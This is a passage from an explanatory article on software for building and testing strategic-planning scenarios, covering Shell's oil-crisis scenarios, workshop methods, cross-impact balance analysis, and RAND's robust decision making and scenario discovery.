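# Computer models for building and testing scenarios in strategic planning

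## What scenarios are for and how planners write them by hand

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without predicting it. A planning team writes a few short accounts of how the world around an organisation might develop, then checks how the organisation's plans would fare in each. Each account, called a scenario, describes one plausible future and how it comes about. The scenarios a team uses together form a scenario set. Companies, armed forces and governments use the method mostly for decisions whose benefits take years to appear, such as building a refinery or adopting a climate policy. Most teams still write their scenarios by hand, in meetings. Researchers have built software to take over parts of this work, and judging that software requires knowing what the planners are trying to do.

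### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what its author expects to happen and turns out right or wrong when the date arrives, whereas a scenario doesn't claim that the future it describes will happen. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, writers usually use "prediction" and "forecast" for the statements they are most confident in, "projection" when they are less sure, and "scenario" when they claim the least confidence. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) notes that oil at $20 a barrel and oil at $40 are two forecasts under different assumptions, rather than two scenarios. A scenario also has to explain what leads to the price.

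The word "scenario" comes from film and theatre, where it means an outline with just enough plot and character to follow. In the 1940s and 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, borrowed it for the sketches of international crises that players in their exercises had to respond to. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, defined a scenario in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Kahn and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, added that the sequence should focus attention on causal processes and decision points, a purpose restated in *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026). A reader should see why one event leads to the next and where somebody could have chosen otherwise. Kahn thought that writing the steps out forces analysts to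 face details they would otherwise skip, and supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

Kahn and Wiener also did some forecasting. Their essay in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) starts from a "surprise-free" projection, the future that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility, and describes several variations on it.

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how two corporate planners, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell, then changed the meaning of "scenario". They dropped Kahn's sequence of events and kept the end state, so that a scenario became an alternative future state, regardless of the steps leading to it. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four futures, while Wack's team assigned none. Scholars have complained about the confusion over the term ever since, as *Defining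 scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) documents. The disagreement matters for software because a program that produces end states is very different from one that produces sequences of events.

### Shell and the oil crisis

Shell's scenarios of the early 1970s made the method famous. Wack (1985), who ran the work, gives the most detailed account of them in *Scenarios*. He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, and they fail at turning points, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

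Shell planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies inside the company suggested that this assumption was about to fail because spare oil capacity would disappear and the buyers' market would become a sellers' market. Wack's first attempts to use scenarios to plan for this change did not work. At Shell's French company, the team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, into four scenarios. These yielded only obvious and conflicting advice. Describing all four in the detail of a normal plan would also have almost quadrupled the work, which later led Shell to develop flexible simulation models. A broader set of scenarios for the whole group covered a wide range of futures, and each scenario was internally consistent, but top management could not use the set.

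The team made progress when it looked at who owned the oil and what they wanted. Wack separates uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, high water will arrive downstream within days. The planners studied each oil exporter and found that no country had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the income that pumping them quickly would bring. Saudi Arabia, for one, would earn more than its government could usefully spend. Production was therefore unlikely to rise enough to meet the demand that everyone forecast.

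In September 1972 the team showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption came with the renegotiation of a price agreement in 1975, followed by a market solution, government intervention or an unresolved energy crisis. Most Shell managers assumed there would somehow be enough oil, and the B family showed what that would require. One B scenario needed ten years of low economic growth. Another needed three miracles at once: very large finds in every oil region, producers willing to deplete their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with a B scenario as a check.

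The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, well before the date in the A family of scenarios. Shell's own history of the scenario team (2013) describes decision makers who were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. Wack, however, reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. A redesigned set in 1973 did better, but it took the embargo to convince the remaining doubters. Both accounts come from inside the company, and there is no way to know how Shell would have done without scenarios. The episode supports the narrower claim that a good analysis of the oil producers reached senior managers in a form some of them used. An article in Harvard Business Review (2013) makes the related point that Shell's style of planning was never really about predicting the future.

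### A workshop, step by step

The approach that grew out of Kahn's and Wack's work is called "intuitive logics", and Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call it the standard scenario method in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. People usually carry it out in a workshop, a facilitated meeting where they choose the drivers and write the scenarios by hand. A driver is an uncertain factor whose outcome distinguishes one future from another, and its possible values are called its states. In *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, Mitchell describes a ten-hour version for 12 to 15 people; the full process takes from two weeks to several months. An invented example, a port authority, illustrates the steps.

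The group first turns the decision at stake into a narrow focal question with a time limit. For the port, the question might be whether to build a second container terminal within five years.

Next, the planners list the drivers. In Mitchell's version, each participant writes three short answers under each of five headings (social, technological, environmental, economic and political), each on its own sticky note. Fifteen people produce 225 notes. Everyone reads theirs aloud and puts them on the wall, which gets the quiet members talking before the confident ones decide the outcome.

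The group then rates each factor as low, medium or high on two scales: how much it would affect the answer, and how uncertain its course is. Mitchell aims to have 15 to 30% of the factors rate high on both. From these, the participants form two axes and label the opposite ends of each. An axis can be a single driver or a group of related ones. If the two axes are similar, the scenarios will be too. The port's planners might choose trade, open or closed, and ship fuel, cheap or expensive. Crossing these axes gives the two-by-two grid.

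| | Fuel cheap | Fuel expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade open** | *Full Steam*: giant ships, long routes, crowded quays | *Slow Boats*: steady trade on fewer, slower sailings |
| **Trade closed** | *Idle Cranes*: shipping costs little but tariffs keep cargo away | *Home Waters*: nearby suppliers and small coastal vessels |

Four small teams, drawn at random, each write up one quadrant as a pen-picture, a prose sketch that a decision-maker can read in minutes. Mitchell wants each one to have a title, characters, a conflict, and a beginning, middle and end. The pen-picture for *Home Waters* might describe how a tariff dispute shuts two of the port's largest markets in the second year, manufacturers move their suppliers closer, and by the fifth year small ships are queuing for berths designed for large ones.

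In the last step, the planners test their plan by working out what would happen to it in each of the four scenarios. A terminal sized for the largest ships pays off in *Full Steam* but loses money wherever trade has closed. A terminal built in two stages earns less in the best case but remains viable in the others. This comparison is the purpose of the exercise, but Mitchell's ten-hour version omits most of it, because participants choose a single scenario and base their recommendations on that. They gain practice in strategic thinking but test their plan against only one future, much as they would with a forecast.

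### The cone of plausibility

Intelligence analysts often use a variant called the cone of plausibility, which needs no grid. The present is pictured as the tip of a cone that widens with time, and every future inside the cone is plausible. The analyst lists the drivers and writes down an assumption about how each will behave over the period. Together, these assumptions produce a baseline scenario. The analyst then changes one or more of them and works out what follows, producing alternatives on either side of the baseline. Some analysts add a wild card, a drastic event that they think improbable.

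Dhami, Wicke and Önkal, in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, trained people in the technique and asked them what might happen within six months of a Turkish government ban on Syrian refugees entering the country. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, which amounted to a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The cone can include more than two drivers, and one person can use it alone. Its weakness is that every alternative starts from what the analyst already expected.

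### Five standards

Planners judge scenarios by five standards, which Abdelwahed and colleagues collect from the scenario literature. A scenario is plausible if it can happen, however unlikely, and planners treat all scenarios in a set as equally plausible. It is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. For example, a scenario that combines record container traffic with closed borders fails this standard unless it includes an explanation. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand and the organisation's concerns, so one that is useful to a port may be useless to a hospital. It is challenging if it goes against the organisation's conventional expectations. The set must also be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure and are not just variations on one base case.

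Other lists include more criteria. Davis, Jetter and Giabbanelli (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Construction of Simulation Scenarios*, also mention creativity and transparency. None of the criteria requires a scenario to come true. Davis and colleagues explain that planners validate a scenario by checking that they carried out each step rigorously. Planners do not usually compare it with what later happened.

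Plausibility is an awkward criterion for scenarios. Kahn called it a great virtue but warned against considering only the most plausible futures, because many historical events would have seemed implausible to most observers beforehand. The Climate Change Science Program requires a scenario to be likely enough to deserve busy people's attention, which reintroduces a rough judgement of probability. A computer program that removed every implausible scenario would have lost Shell's three-miracles scenario, which broke this criterion on purpose. Wack considered its supply figures impossible and used them to show managers what their own expectations depended on.

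### Why planners turned to computers

Two drivers with two states each give four combinations, few enough to draw as a grid on a whiteboard. In general, *n* drivers with *k* states each give *k*ⁿ combinations, so ten drivers with three states each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Planners in a workshop write three to five scenarios. Spending just one minute on each combination would take them 984 hours. Ten drivers also form 45 different pairs, and each pair makes a different grid.

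These figures count only the possible end states. Five independent events can happen in 120 different orders, and Abdelwahed and colleagues argue for automation partly because no analyst can write out every sequence by hand.

Still, the large number is a weak argument on its own, because many of the 59,049 combinations are self-contradictory and many more differ in ways that would not change the decision. Wack also came to think that even six scenarios had been far too many to show managers. Software has to help planners narrow the thousands to a handful, and do it better than they would by voting on sticky notes.

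Another complaint is that workshops reproduce the biases of the experts who attend. Tunnel vision leads them to favour familiar futures, and anchoring ties each story to the first assumption anyone voiced. Scenario planning is meant to correct these biases, but Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing a 2023 review of reviews, describe the evidence that it does so as mixed. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center that shows how it can fail. A hand-picked team wrote three scenarios in which it took emerging commercial and international space capabilities seriously. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced the traditional assumptions. Some of the team's ideas, including partnerships with industry, took hold later.

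Writing scenarios by hand is also expensive, because finding and interviewing experts, doing desk research and drafting the narratives all take time. Few organisations can repeat the exercise whenever conditions change. A set of scenarios written before a war or a new tariff may be out of date within weeks, while the next workshop is a year away. Abdelwahed and colleagues think these burdens have largely confined structured scenario planning to organisations that can support a dedicated foresight team.

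Software might take over several of these jobs. It could list drivers by scanning news, patents and reports, though Davis and colleagues found only eleven studies that used text mining to help build scenarios when they searched the literature up to February 2022. For planners who think of a scenario as an end state, the natural use of a computer is to check all the combinations and discard those that contradict themselves. Modellers would rather simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Researchers closer to Kahn want a program that searches for chains of events leading from the present to different outcomes. Language models, AI systems trained on text, can draft the pen-pictures and stand in for the experts.

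*An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) describes a formal school that treats scenario development as a rational, analytical exercise, often with computer simulation, and an intuitive school that treats it as an art. Some in the intuitive school argue that computers should play only a small part, because participants learn more from building the scenarios than anyone learns from reading them.

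## Checking combinations of drivers for contradictions

If a scenario is an end state, it consists of one state for each driver, and the planner has to find states that fit together. One reason to give this task to a computer is that people are bad at it. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) gives the example of ten drivers, each of which can act on the other nine. That makes 90 possible influences, and in an average study about half of them matter, so anyone combining the drivers by intuition would have to weigh about 45 influences at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit for reliable judgement at about seven interacting items, and later research suggests the limit is even lower.

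Workshop participants who cut the drivers down to two, or settle on the first few combinations that sound right, never find out which others they missed. A computer can apply one simple test to every combination in seconds, and anyone who doubts the result can look up why a combination passed or failed. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, regards consistency as a safeguard against arbitrariness.

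Weimer-Jehle supports the case for software with an analogy from the researcher Vanessa Schweizer. Since 1954 psychologists have argued over whether experts or simple formulas better predict which therapies will work and which offenders will reoffend, and the evidence favours the formulas. Schweizer likens the experts to a scenario workshop and the formulas to software. The analogy is limited because nobody can score a set of scenarios the way psychologists could score predictions, by counting how many offenders reoffended. Weimer-Jehle considers human reasoning deeper and more adaptable, and claims an advantage for the computer only where many shallow checks are worth more than a few deep ones.

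### Morphological analysis

In *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios*, Seeve (2018) traces the oldest test of this kind to Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer who used it in the 1940s to study the shapes of physical objects and later extended it to abstract problems. Robert Ayres proposed using it for scenarios in 1969, and Tom Ritchey has since developed a computer-aided version called general morphological analysis.

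The planners draw a grid with one column for each driver and list the driver's possible states underneath. A scenario takes one state from every column. For each pair of states from different columns, the planners judge whether both could hold at once. At the port, for example, closed borders and record container traffic could not occur together. With ten drivers of three states each, ruling out a single pair removes 6,561 of the 59,049 combinations, and there are only 405 pairs to judge.

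Ruling out every combination that contains a vetoed pair often still leaves far too many. Ritchey's typical problem has six to ten drivers and starts with 50,000 to 5 million combinations, of which thousands may remain. A veto can also be too strict, because it eliminates a combination with 44 plausible pairs and one doubtful pair. Seeve instead grades each pair and averages the grades, so one doubtful pair lowers a combination's score without eliminating it.

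Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, a network of public bodies and companies responsible for maintaining critical supplies, used this method in 2017 and 2018 to write scenarios for 2030. In a first workshop, its representatives and outside experts chose ten drivers, among them the state of security, the global economy and the development of the EU, and gave each driver four states. That made 1,048,576 possible combinations and 720 pairs of states. Consultants from Capful, the firm running the project, graded the pairs from −3 to +3 in about one working day. The participants discussed the grades at the next workshop and changed some of them.

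The software kept the 3,000 combinations with the highest average grades. To find a few that differed from one another, the team used multiple correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that plots each combination as a dot on a flat map, with similar combinations generally close together. The team chose five starting points from different parts of the map. Their average grades ran from 1.87 down to 1.36, so the team accepted some loss of consistency to get more variety.

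Five of the forty states, including intensified terrorism and financial crises, appeared in none of the five scenarios. The team added them by hand, either by merging a scenario with a similar one or by giving a driver a second state. One of the final scenarios has both rival blocs and protectionism, for example. The software had not tested these combinations, only their separate parts. After these changes, the participants wrote the stories, with timelines in three stages up to 2030.

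The map can also mislead, because its two dimensions captured only about 31% of the variation among the combinations. Seeve points out two neighbouring dots whose combinations share only three of their ten states. Participants liked not having to reduce the future to two axes, although this comes from informal remarks reported by the method's developer.

### Cross-impact balances

A grade for coexistence can show that open trade and strong growth go together, but not which one promotes the other. Kosow contrasts tests based on such grades with cross-impact balances, which rely on judgements of cause and effect. Weimer-Jehle, of the University of Stuttgart, devised the method in 2001 for a study of electricity markets and published it in 2006. Unlike earlier forms of cross-impact analysis, it doesn't require probabilities.

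Experts fill in a cross-impact matrix, a table of judgements of how far each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. To test a scenario, the program takes each driver in turn and adds up the influences on each of its possible states. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, the score of state *l* of driver *j* is

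θ(*j*, *l*) = Σ *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*), summed over every driver *i* other than *j*

where *zᵢ* is the state of driver *i* in the scenario and *C*(*zᵢ* → *l*) is the matrix entry for its effect on state *l*. A scenario is consistent if every driver is in its highest-scoring state:

θ(*j*, *zⱼ*) ≥ θ(*j*, *l*) for every driver *j* and every state *l*

A tie counts as a pass, and one driver in the wrong state is enough to fail the whole scenario.

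Suppose a planner has three drivers: trade (open or closed), growth (strong or weak) and relations between the major powers (calm or tense). The planner judges that open trade adds 2 to strong growth and 1 to calm relations. Strong growth adds 1 each to open trade and calm relations. Calm relations add 2 to open trade and 1 to strong growth. Switching either the source or the target to its opposite state reverses the sign, so closed trade subtracts 2 from strong growth and adds 2 to weak growth. In the full matrix, the rows are the sources of influence and the columns are the targets.

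| | Open | Closed | Strong | Weak | Calm | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Closed** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Strong** | +1 | −1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Weak** | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Calm** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Tense** | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |

The scenario open-strong-tense fails on both trade and relations. Open trade gets +1 from strong growth and −2 from tense relations, for a total of −1, which is lower than closed trade's score of +1. Open trade and strong growth together give tense relations a score of −2, which is lower than the +2 they give calm relations.

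The next table lists the score of each driver's chosen state in all eight combinations. A combination fails if any of its scores is negative, because the opposite state always has the same score with the sign reversed.

| Combination | Trade | Growth | Relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, strong, calm | +3 | +3 | +2 | Pass |
| Open, strong, tense | −1 | +1 | −2 | Fail |
| Open, weak, calm | +1 | −3 | 0 | Fail |
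| Open, weak, tense | −3 | −1 | 0 | Fail |
| Closed, strong, calm | −3 | −1 | 0 | Fail |
| Closed, strong, tense | +1 | −3 | 0 | Fail |
| Closed, weak, calm | −1 | +1 | −2 | Fail |
| Closed, weak, tense | +3 | +3 | +2 | Pass |

The two remaining scenarios are exact opposites because the scores are symmetric. Weimer-Jehle proves that in a mirror-image matrix like this one, the opposite of any consistent scenario is also consistent. If a planner fills in half the table and reverses the signs for the rest, the consistent scenarios will therefore always come in opposite pairs.

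### Succession

An inconsistent scenario can serve as a starting point for finding a consistent one. In a procedure called succession, the program moves each driver to its highest-scoring state, recalculates the scores and repeats. Starting from open-strong-tense, the first update changes trade to closed and relations to calm, giving closed-strong-calm. Trade and growth are now both in the wrong state, so the second update gives open-weak-calm. The third gives open-strong-calm, after which nothing changes. When the scores for calm and tense relations tie at zero along the way, the program leaves relations as they are. Of the eight possible starting points, four lead to each of the two consistent scenarios.

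Succession can also cycle through several combinations without settling on one. Suppose a second expert thinks that open trade breeds rivalry, changes its effect on calm relations from +1 to −2, and adjusts the other signs to match. None of the eight combinations then passes the check. If the program starts from open-strong-tense, trade closes first. Growth then weakens as relations calm down. Trade reopens next, and finally growth recovers and the rivalry returns, so the program is back at open-strong-tense. Weimer-Jehle proves that every matrix leads to at least one fixed scenario or one cycle, because the number of combinations is finite.

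### Somewhereland and the software

The method's tutorial uses an invented country called Somewhereland, which has six drivers, including the government, foreign policy and social cohesion. Five drivers have three possible states and one has two, which makes 486 combinations, and 10 of them pass the check for contradictions. Weimer-Jehle works through one that fails, where correcting the state of one driver puts another in the wrong state. This knock-on effect is easy to miss when judging a story as a whole.

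Another of Weimer-Jehle's examples has five acquaintances, each of whom can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. Their opinions are linked through other people. The computer reveals this link, which nobody had to notice when filling in the matrix and which checking one pair at a time would miss.

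Most published studies run these calculations in ScenarioWizard, a free program. A Stuttgart group maintains it, and the group's web page, ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, lists projects on subjects including Lima's water supply, childhood obesity and counterfeit medicines. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of interacting global crises with ten drivers, each with three to five possible states. The program looks for combinations in which the states of all ten drivers support one another.

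### Whose opinions, and how many

The method does exact arithmetic on scores that are opinions. Weimer-Jehle lists this among its limits, saying that the method studies mental models of reality, not reality itself. In the three-driver example, one expert's different view of trade reduced the number of scenarios from two to none. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) reports a more general objection from Salo and colleagues that consistency rules can let through very few scenarios or none.

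Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying the whole matrix by any positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged, so an expert who scores every influence half as strongly as a colleague gets the same scenarios. Disagreements about the relative strength of influences, or about whether an influence helps or hinders, can change the scenarios. One remedy in the 2023 book is to evaluate each expert's matrix separately and compare the resulting scenarios. This at least shows planners which disagreements affect the outcome.

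Analysts can also build uncertainty into the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) does this for Germany's energy transition, using a matrix that a language model filled in. Every score has a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The program draws a new value at random around each score, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least, and repeats the whole analysis 10,000 times. A scenario that keeps passing as the scores vary does not depend on any single score being exactly right.

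Ross used the same matrix to look for outcomes that a single best estimate would miss. When the scores were uncertain and random shocks disturbed them further, 2.8% of 500 simulated pathways ended in high emissions, compared with zero or nearly zero in the other sets of runs. Ross makes clear that this figure is not a probability of high emissions. It also depends on the assumption that uncertainty about the scores grows steadily with each period. Sampling also can't account for drivers that the experts forgot to include.

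Filling in the matrix also takes a lot of work. With *n* drivers of *k* states each, a complete matrix has *n*(*n* − 1)*k*² entries, so ten drivers with three states each need 810 scores and fifteen need 1,890. The number of scores grows far more slowly than the number of combinations, which reaches about 14 million for fifteen drivers. It is still a lot to ask of busy experts, who are unlikely to give the later scores much thought once they are tired.

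Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, tried crowdsourcing the work for scenarios of renewable energy adoption. They identified 36 factors from 81 published articles, which would have meant 1,260 influences between factors, even without considering separate states. They used the strengths of relationships reported in the articles to narrow the list to seven factors, each either high or low. Then they posted a survey on the social network X and asked for experts. Within two weeks, 31 people had qualified by meeting criteria such as five years' experience or a publication in the field, but only 14 finished. The researchers suspect that the questionnaire's length and difficulty put the others off. They used the median answer for each entry in the matrix.

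Two of the 128 combinations passed, one with all seven factors high and the other with all seven low. Thompson and colleagues concede that this may be predictable. All the non-zero scores in their matrix favour pairing high states with high and low with low, so there was little else for the program to find. To get a third scenario, they relaxed the test to accept a shortfall of up to two points. In that scenario, four of the seven factors are in a state that scores two points below the alternative. The experiment shows that planners can recruit a geographically mixed panel quickly, but not that a crowd produces more interesting scenarios than a group meeting in person. Taking the median also discards disagreements that might have led to more interesting scenarios.

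### End states and upheavals

Even with perfect scores, the output lists states without explaining how the world reaches them. Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test and still be hard to justify as a story. The steps of succession are a search procedure and don't describe how events would unfold. If the program corrects only the worst-placed driver each time, it goes from open-strong-tense to open-strong-calm in one step instead of three. Weimer-Jehle describes four such updating rules. All four find the same consistent scenarios, but they can take different routes and end in different cycles.

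To recover part of the story from the matrix, the 2023 book suggests extracting the influences at work in a particular scenario and ordering the drivers so that, as far as possible, each follows from those before it. The result explains why the states hold together, but it still has no dates. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) is one of several attempts to add time. Ross and Ross divide 2025 to 2050 into five-year periods and run succession within each, carrying the result forward to the next. Ross calls this "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating the pathways as real dynamics tested against data.

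A deeper objection is that the test favours stability. Kosow reports a view from research on how societies change, that inconsistencies are signs of change and that removing them removes the most interesting futures. Open-strong-tense failed the test above, yet Europe before 1914 combined heavy trade and economic growth with very tense relations. That combination did not last, but it held long enough to matter, and a program that deleted it would have served a planner in 1912 badly.

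A consistent scenario can still describe turmoil. One of Somewhereland's ten scenarios, "Society in crisis", includes social unrest that the other drivers sustain. Planners can also impose a shock on the matrix, such as a global economic crisis, and see which scenarios remain consistent. Both techniques show where a system settles, but not the upheaval it goes through to get there.

Ross tries to capture the upheaval by measuring how far each step of a pathway is from consistency. For the worst-placed driver, Ross subtracts the score of its best alternative state from the score of its present state, which gives −4 for open-strong-tense. In one set of runs, Ross applied an unusually strong shock in 2030 and limited the number of updates in each period, so that the system might not have time to settle. On average, 43% of the periods ended in an inconsistent state. Much of that figure results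 from the limit on updates, so it is weak evidence about the energy transition, but the approach keeps unstable combinations that the standard test would delete.

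## Simulating thousands of futures and finding where a plan fails

A consistency check can show that open trade, strong growth and calm relations fit together, but it doesn't test the plan. If a new terminal would earn about the same in that future as in its opposite, distinguishing between the two is of no use to the port. Researchers at RAND start with the plan instead. They simulate it under thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions that the failures have in common, and use those conditions as the scenarios.

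Lempert (2017), who directs RAND's centre for long-range policy, argues in *Scenarios Emergent!* that scenarios should come out of the analysis instead of going into it. He points out that experts who pick scenarios in advance have to guess which uncertainties will matter. The port's planners chose trade and ship fuel. If the terminal's success depends on what a rival port does, none of their four scenarios includes that danger. A simulation can test the plan against every uncertainty in the model.

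The approach also suits people who disagree. Lempert uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions will lead to. Conventional analysis requires them to agree on assumptions first, which they may never do. At the port, a manager who expects a trade boom and one who expects a tariff war don't have to settle their argument if they can find a terminal design that would work in either case.

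### Exploratory modelling

The idea behind this method comes from Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) contrasted exploratory modelling with predictive modelling, and *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) defined it as the use of computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems. Engineers can test a predictive model against experiments and then trust its output. Nobody can do that with a model of a future war or of the world economy in 2050, so a run of such a model shows what follows from one set of assumptions and is not a prediction.

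Bankes makes the point with a story in which the American Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the most realistic combat simulation ever built. The best experts define it, and it grows to several million lines of code. Setting up the hundreds of thousands of inputs takes so long that the operators can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic results, each repair risks new bugs, and the Chiefs eventually abandon the model and start work on its successor.

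Bankes recommends using several small models, each designed for a particular question. The analyst starts with a coarse one, finds out which factors affect the answer, and adds detail only to those. A small model also runs quickly enough for the analyst to try thousands of assumptions.

### From a plan to its failures

Robust decision making is RAND's procedure for simulating thousands of futures and finding where a plan fails. A robust plan performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future that seems most likely. In an experiment reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people who worked with scenarios chose robust strategies more often than people who worked with forecasts.

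Planners first define the problem's uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures, the four headings listed in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018). At the port, the uncertainties might be trade growth, fuel prices, interest rates, construction costs and the year in which a rival port opens its own deep-water terminal. The levers are the port's own choices, such as the size of the terminal. The relationships are the equations that calculate traffic and income from the uncertainties and levers, and the measures are the results that matter to the port. Suppose the plan is to build the whole terminal at once, and that it fails if the terminal has not covered its costs after 15 years.

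The computer then samples the uncertainties. A common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each driver's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses one value from each slice. This covers every driver's range evenly in 1,000 runs, whereas testing every combination of ten values for each of the five drivers would take 100,000. The model calculates the result for each sampled future, and the analyst marks it as a success or a failure. In this invented example, the plan fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs.

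An algorithm then searches for conditions that the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. The planners use the results to revise the plan, then run the new version through the same futures. The port might build half the terminal now and the rest only if traffic passes a set level. That could cut the failures from 200 to 70, but those 70 would probably have a different cause, such as construction costs that rise sharply before work on the second half starts. The planners repeat the cycle until they can accept the remaining weaknesses.

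People usually propose the plans, but a computer can also search for them. Eker and Kwakkel tried this on a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. The usual search looks for the best plans in a single reference future, so it can miss a plan that is slightly worse in that future but much safer in others. When they also searched in several unfavourable and very different futures, they found more robust plans and a wider choice of trade-offs.

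This is a lot of work for a simple decision. Lempert recommends the method when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the planners have many ways to hedge. Ordinary scenario planning is enough for simpler problems, and a conventional forecast is enough when people understand the uncertainty well.

### Trimming the box

The most widely used algorithm for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM treats each run as a point in a space with one dimension for each driver. It looks for a box in that space that contains many failures and few successes. A box is a set of limits on the drivers, such as trade growth below 1% a year.

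The first box contains all 1,000 runs, and 20% of them are failures. The program tests cutting a thin slice from either end of each driver's range. With slices of 5%, the 50 runs with the fastest trade growth might include only one failure, so cutting them would leave 199 failures in 950 runs, or 20.9%. The 50 runs with the cheapest fuel might include six failures, so cutting those instead would leave 20.4%. The program makes the cut that leaves the higher failure rate, then repeats the process on the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one poor choice does limited damage. After the trimming, the program checks whether putting any slices back would improve the box.

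Two figures describe the result. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that fail. For a box of 180 runs that contains 150 of the 200 failures:

coverage = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = 150 / 180 = 83%

Only 50 of the 820 runs outside the box (about 6%) fail. The box therefore separates dangerous futures from fairly safe ones, though a quarter of all failures lie outside it.

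Every cut tends to raise density and lower coverage. PRIM keeps the whole series of boxes so that the analyst can choose one. For the port, four boxes from the series might look like this. Each row adds a condition to the row above.

| Added condition | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Trade grows by less than 1% a year | 400 | 184 | 92% | 46% |
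| A rival terminal opens within six years | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Interest rates stay above 5% | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

The third box is probably the most useful. The fourth is purer, but it leaves out most of the failures and takes longer to explain. Fuel, one of the two axes in the workshop's grid, does not appear at all.

The density of 83% depends on how the analyst sampled the runs, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail if trade is slow and a rival opens. Sampling evenly across a driver's range gives unlikely values the same weight as likely ones.

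A limit on a driver can also be an accident of the sample. Analysts can check for this by rerunning the algorithm on random subsets of the runs and seeing which drivers keep turning up. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, reproduces an example in which analysts of an American renewable energy policy made 882 runs and treated the costliest 10% as failures. Their box put limits on four drivers. One of these, the cost of producing biofuel, turned up in 90% of the repeats, while no driver outside the box turned up in more than 40%. But biofuel cost would have failed a standard significance test, with a value of 0.19, so the analysts had to decide for themselves whether to keep it.

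### From a box to a pen-picture

A box is a list of limits, and few managers will remember it. Somebody still has to turn it into a story. For the port's third box, the pen-picture might read:

*The Rival Quay.* In the second year, the port along the coast borrows heavily to deepen its channel. Our harbour director keeps building, sure there will be enough trade for both. But manufacturers are moving production closer to their customers, and trade hardly grows. The rival opens in year five and offers the largest shipping line a ten-year discount. By year eight half our new berths are empty, and the director is cutting fees to keep the remaining customers.

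Only the slow trade and the rival's opening date come from the box. The writer invented the discount, the director and the reason for the slow trade, which could equally have been a tariff war or a long recession. One box can therefore support quite different stories. The writer can keep the story close to the simulation by choosing a run near the middle of the box and using that run's dates and traffic figures.

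### The Colorado River

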